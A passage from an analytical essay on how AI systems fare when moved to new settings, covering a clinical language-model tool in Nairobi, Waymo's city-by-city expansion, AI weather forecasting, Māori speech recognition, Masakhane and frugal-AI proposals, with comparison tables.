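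The raw and adjusted results have opposite signs partly because the clinics' patients were unevenly split between the two groups. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the group with the tool but only 9 percent of those in the group without it. If a clinic like that sees sicker patients, the tool will look worse than it is. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Notes and treatment plans again improved, and the researchers found no harm they could attribute to the tool, though the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

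Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, or $16,000 a year if Penda used it for all 400,000 annual visits. Patients spent about $0.15 less each on antibiotics. The $0.04 excludes pay for the people who wrote the instructions, repaired the software and coached the officers, which probably came to much more than the cost of running the model. Penda can switch to another company's model without rebuilding the tool, so it depends on large models from abroad but not necessarily on OpenAI's.

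An older, simpler tool may have done more than the language model. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added decision trees to its records system, with reminders for some common conditions. Within a year, officers followed national guidelines more than 90 percent of the time, compared with a national baseline of 40 percent, though Penda was also making other improvements during that period. The decision trees couldn't help with unusual cases, which was one reason Penda tried a language model.

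### Waymo, one city at a time

Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, opened its driverless taxis to the public around Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 it was also carrying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company uses largely the same driving software everywhere, but maps each new city and tests its cars there before taking passengers.

Waymo's driverless cars have a very good safety record. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, they were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to an analysis reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to a favourable choice of method.

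An average over so many miles is a poor guide to safety in a new city, though. If Waymo's cars drove 5 million of those miles in one city and crashed three times as often there as elsewhere, the 82 percent figure would drop only to about 81. People in that city would need separate figures to notice the higher crash rate, for the same reason that fairness researchers want disaggregated evaluations.

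In Austin, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district reported more violations after a first repair, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled the software across its fleet. Using the same software in every city was an advantage here, because a fault noticed in one city led to a change in all of them.

In November 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure in California, where the company had years of experience. One car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from freeways on November 11, and the company paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

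Waymo had divided its expansion mainly by city, but the kind of road mattered more here. According to Waymo, nobody was hurt, so even an up-to-date count of injury crashes would not have shown the problem.

### When both sides already work at a large scale

The clinics were particular places using a general technology. *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (Martin and Lin, 2026) studies weather forecasting, which doesn't fit that description because forecasters were working with data from the whole planet long before AI companies took an interest in the field. Martin and Lin interviewed 18 people in the United States who worked in or around weather forecasting, at government agencies, universities and companies. Fifteen of them used AI in their daily work.

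They define a "regime of scale" as the way a field organizes institutions, equipment and standards for good data to work at a large scale. Meteorology has what they call state scale. National agencies collect measurements from balloons, buoys, satellites and ground stations and combine them into a single picture of the atmosphere. Enormous models then use the laws of physics to calculate how the air will move. The same laws apply to small weather systems and the larger ones that contain them.

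AI companies have entrepreneurial scale, in which more users produce more data, and the data improves the model, which attracts more users. Traditional forecasting lacks this cycle, since a weather app usually gets no more accurate when more people open it. Martin and Lin trace the difference through observations, data and models.

Physics-based weather models benefit most from observations high above the ground, where hills and friction don't disturb the air. Ground stations are more useful for checking forecasts and adapting them to a particular place. Private companies own many ground stations, often placed to suit a customer. A road agency, for example, puts its sensors where the road is dangerous, while a forecasting model would benefit more from evenly spaced sensors. Companies that measure the upper air have mostly had to sell to national agencies, and one chief executive complained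 that this meant "one customer per country".

AI weather models don't use the same equations as conventional ones, so some interviewees hoped the AI models could learn about the global atmosphere from ground measurements, such as wind readings from turbines. If they could, private companies' data would become more valuable. But several interviewees remembered similar talk of data as gold around earlier technologies.

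The second conflict was over the data that AI weather models learn from. The best-known early models, from NVIDIA, Huawei and Google DeepMind, all trained on ERA5, a detailed European record of past weather in which a physics-based model fills the gaps between measurements. One meteorologist called this "a model training a model". The AI models were supposed to do without physics, but they had learned from data partly produced by a physics-based model and could all inherit the same errors.

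Some companies now want to train directly on satellite data instead of the agencies' records. Satellites cover huge areas without anyone having to ask a homeowner for permission to put up a 60-foot pole. But they measure temperature and humidity indirectly, and one interviewee said their readings were "basically models" too. Martin and Lin therefore think satellites appeal to AI companies more because one firm can collect global data without the agencies than because the data are more accurate.

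The third conflict was about what makes a model useful. DeepMind's GraphCast can produce a ten-day global forecast in under a minute, while physics-based models take hours on a supercomputer. In principle, forecasters could use that speed to run thousands of forecasts from slightly different starting points and see how often a storm appears. One machine learning researcher asked what the spread of those forecasts would measure. Meteorologists understand how errors grow in a physics-based model, but may not understand how they grow in an AI model.

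At one workshop, forecasters told a DeepMind researcher that they couldn't use GraphCast, the company's AI weather model, because its output wasn't physically consistent. He offered to optimize it for whatever metrics they cared about. His offer didn't answer the objection, because models of floods, air pollution and oceans take weather forecasts as inputs and are built on the assumption that those forecasts obey physical laws. An agency that switched to AI forecasts might have to replace those models as well.

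The interviews are good evidence of what meteorologists find difficult, but they can't show whose forecasts are more accurate. The sample is small, American and mostly people who work with AI. The two regimes are also easier to combine than the contrast suggests. In December 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration started running a global AI model that it had made by training GraphCast further on its own data, and it kept running its physics-based model too.

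That combination depends on governments continuing to collect and share observations. If companies start selling their measurements to the highest bidder, as Martin and Lin fear, the public record could get worse. This would also hurt AI companies, which trained their first models on that record.

### Local and frugal alternatives

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built a speech recognizer for its own community, to transcribe decades of recordings in te reo Māori. About 186,000 people could hold a conversation in the language at the time of the 2018 census. That year Te Hiku Media asked the public to read sentences aloud, and some 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. The first version of the recognizer got about 86 percent of words right, and a later version reached 92 percent.

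The New Zealand government granted NZ$13 million over seven years for the wider project, about NZ$70 for each person who could converse in Māori. A company that had to recover that sum from subscriptions would probably not have taken the project on. Te Hiku turned down an American company that wanted to buy its recordings, and it licenses its data only for uses that benefit Māori. It relied on speech software from Mozilla and later NVIDIA, and on NVIDIA's chips, but it didn't need anyone else's language model.

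Masakhane is a network of researchers working on African languages. From 2019, its volunteers across the continent collected text, translated it and judged the results, and within a year they had published machine translation results for more than 30 languages. In *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022), David Adelani and colleagues compared translation methods for 16 African languages. The best was to train a large multilingual model further on a few thousand carefully translated sentences.

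Google and Facebook supplied the large models, and Masakhane's members added what those companies lacked. This cost much less than building new models, though part of the saving came from volunteers' unpaid work. In 2025 Google announced a $3 million grant for Masakhane's language work.

Ravindran and colleagues want India to make cheap, limited systems the default for public services. Their framework is a white paper from a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, not government policy. In one example, a farmer wants to know what is wrong with a crop. A decision tree diagnoses the problem from structured soil data, and a small language model on a local computer explains the diagnosis in Tamil, so there is no need for a large model that might have done both.

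Before a system expands, its operators should test it on Indian internet connections, devices and languages, work out the full cost, and keep a way to provide the service without AI. The researchers in Thailand learned the importance of testing under local conditions only after the nurses had started work. Ravindran and colleagues also suggest recording each time an agency uses a large model when a smaller one would have been enough, to measure how much it spends on unnecessary dependence.

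Their plan would reduce that dependence but not end it. Engineers often make a good small model by distillation, which means training it on a large model's answers, so somebody has to pay for the large one first. The white paper says an NVIDIA H100 chip can cost up to $40,000. It reports no deployment results, but Penda's decision trees are some evidence that the simple part of the idea can work.

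The most general proposal comes from Lockwood (2026), who argues in *Equity Bias* that people mistake a conflict between uniformity and adaptability for one between scale and context. An organization would apply shared principles everywhere but let local people influence which features must be standard and which can vary. It would first examine whose knowledge shaped the system, then redesign it with the people it affects and keep checking the results with them, for example through a community board that could require changes.

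Nobody has yet built a system this way. As evidence, Lockwood cites research on dengue fever, in which social media data helped to predict where the disease would spread. But that study used the data to estimate people's movements, which is different from inviting residents to help design a warning system. Lockwood also acknowledges that consultation takes time and staff, so perhaps only well-funded institutions could afford it.

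| Approach | Results so far | Main costs | Dependence on large models made elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media | 92 percent of Māori words correct | Recordings, and NZ$13 million in public funding for the wider project | Little, though it uses foreign software and chips |
| Masakhane | Translation for dozens of languages, and a cheap method of improving it | Mostly volunteers' time, with some grants | High for its best translation systems |
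| India's frugal AI framework | None reported | Shared data, computing and testing | Lower than usual, but distillation needs a large model |
| Equity Bias | None | Consultation and continued checking | Not addressed |

### What stayed the same and what changed

The systems that people actually used can be compared by which parts moved intact.

| Case | Kept the same | Changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
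| Eye screening in Thailand | The program | The referral rule, after problems appeared | Accurate readings, but many rejected images |
| Epic's sepsis model | The model and its definition of sepsis | At first, mainly the alert threshold | Poor predictions that varied between hospitals |
| GPT models in Yoruba | The whole model | Only the language of the questions | Worse than in Spanish, but improving |
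| AI Consult in Nairobi | The model | Instructions, thresholds, timing and staff training | Fewer errors in notes, no clear effect on patients' recovery |
| Waymo | Most of the driving software | Maps and testing for each city | Far fewer injuries, but failures on freeways |
| GraphCast at the US weather agency | The basic model | Further training on the agency's data | In daily use beside the physics-based model |

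These cases suggest that a system tends to fail where its builders made an assumption about the setting that nobody there could correct. They don't support the stronger prediction that a system will fail wherever it is introduced unchanged. In several cases, the expensive central part worked well in the new setting, and the problems came from a clinic's internet connection or a police roadblock. The sepsis model is the main exception, because its predictions themselves were poor.

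Adaptation looks useful in these examples, but none of them proves that it caused the good results. Companies have reasons to publicize successes, as researchers and journalists do to write about a famous company's failure. Nobody compared the adapted version of AI Consult with a standard one by running them in different clinics. Penda could have done so cheaply, because both versions would have used the same model.

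How much work and money it takes to adapt a system depends heavily on which part needs to change. The researchers in Thailand rewrote a rule, and Penda rewrote instructions and coached its staff for about seven weeks during the study. Te Hiku had to collect hundreds of hours of speech before it had anything to adapt, and very few investors would pay for that to serve 186,000 people.
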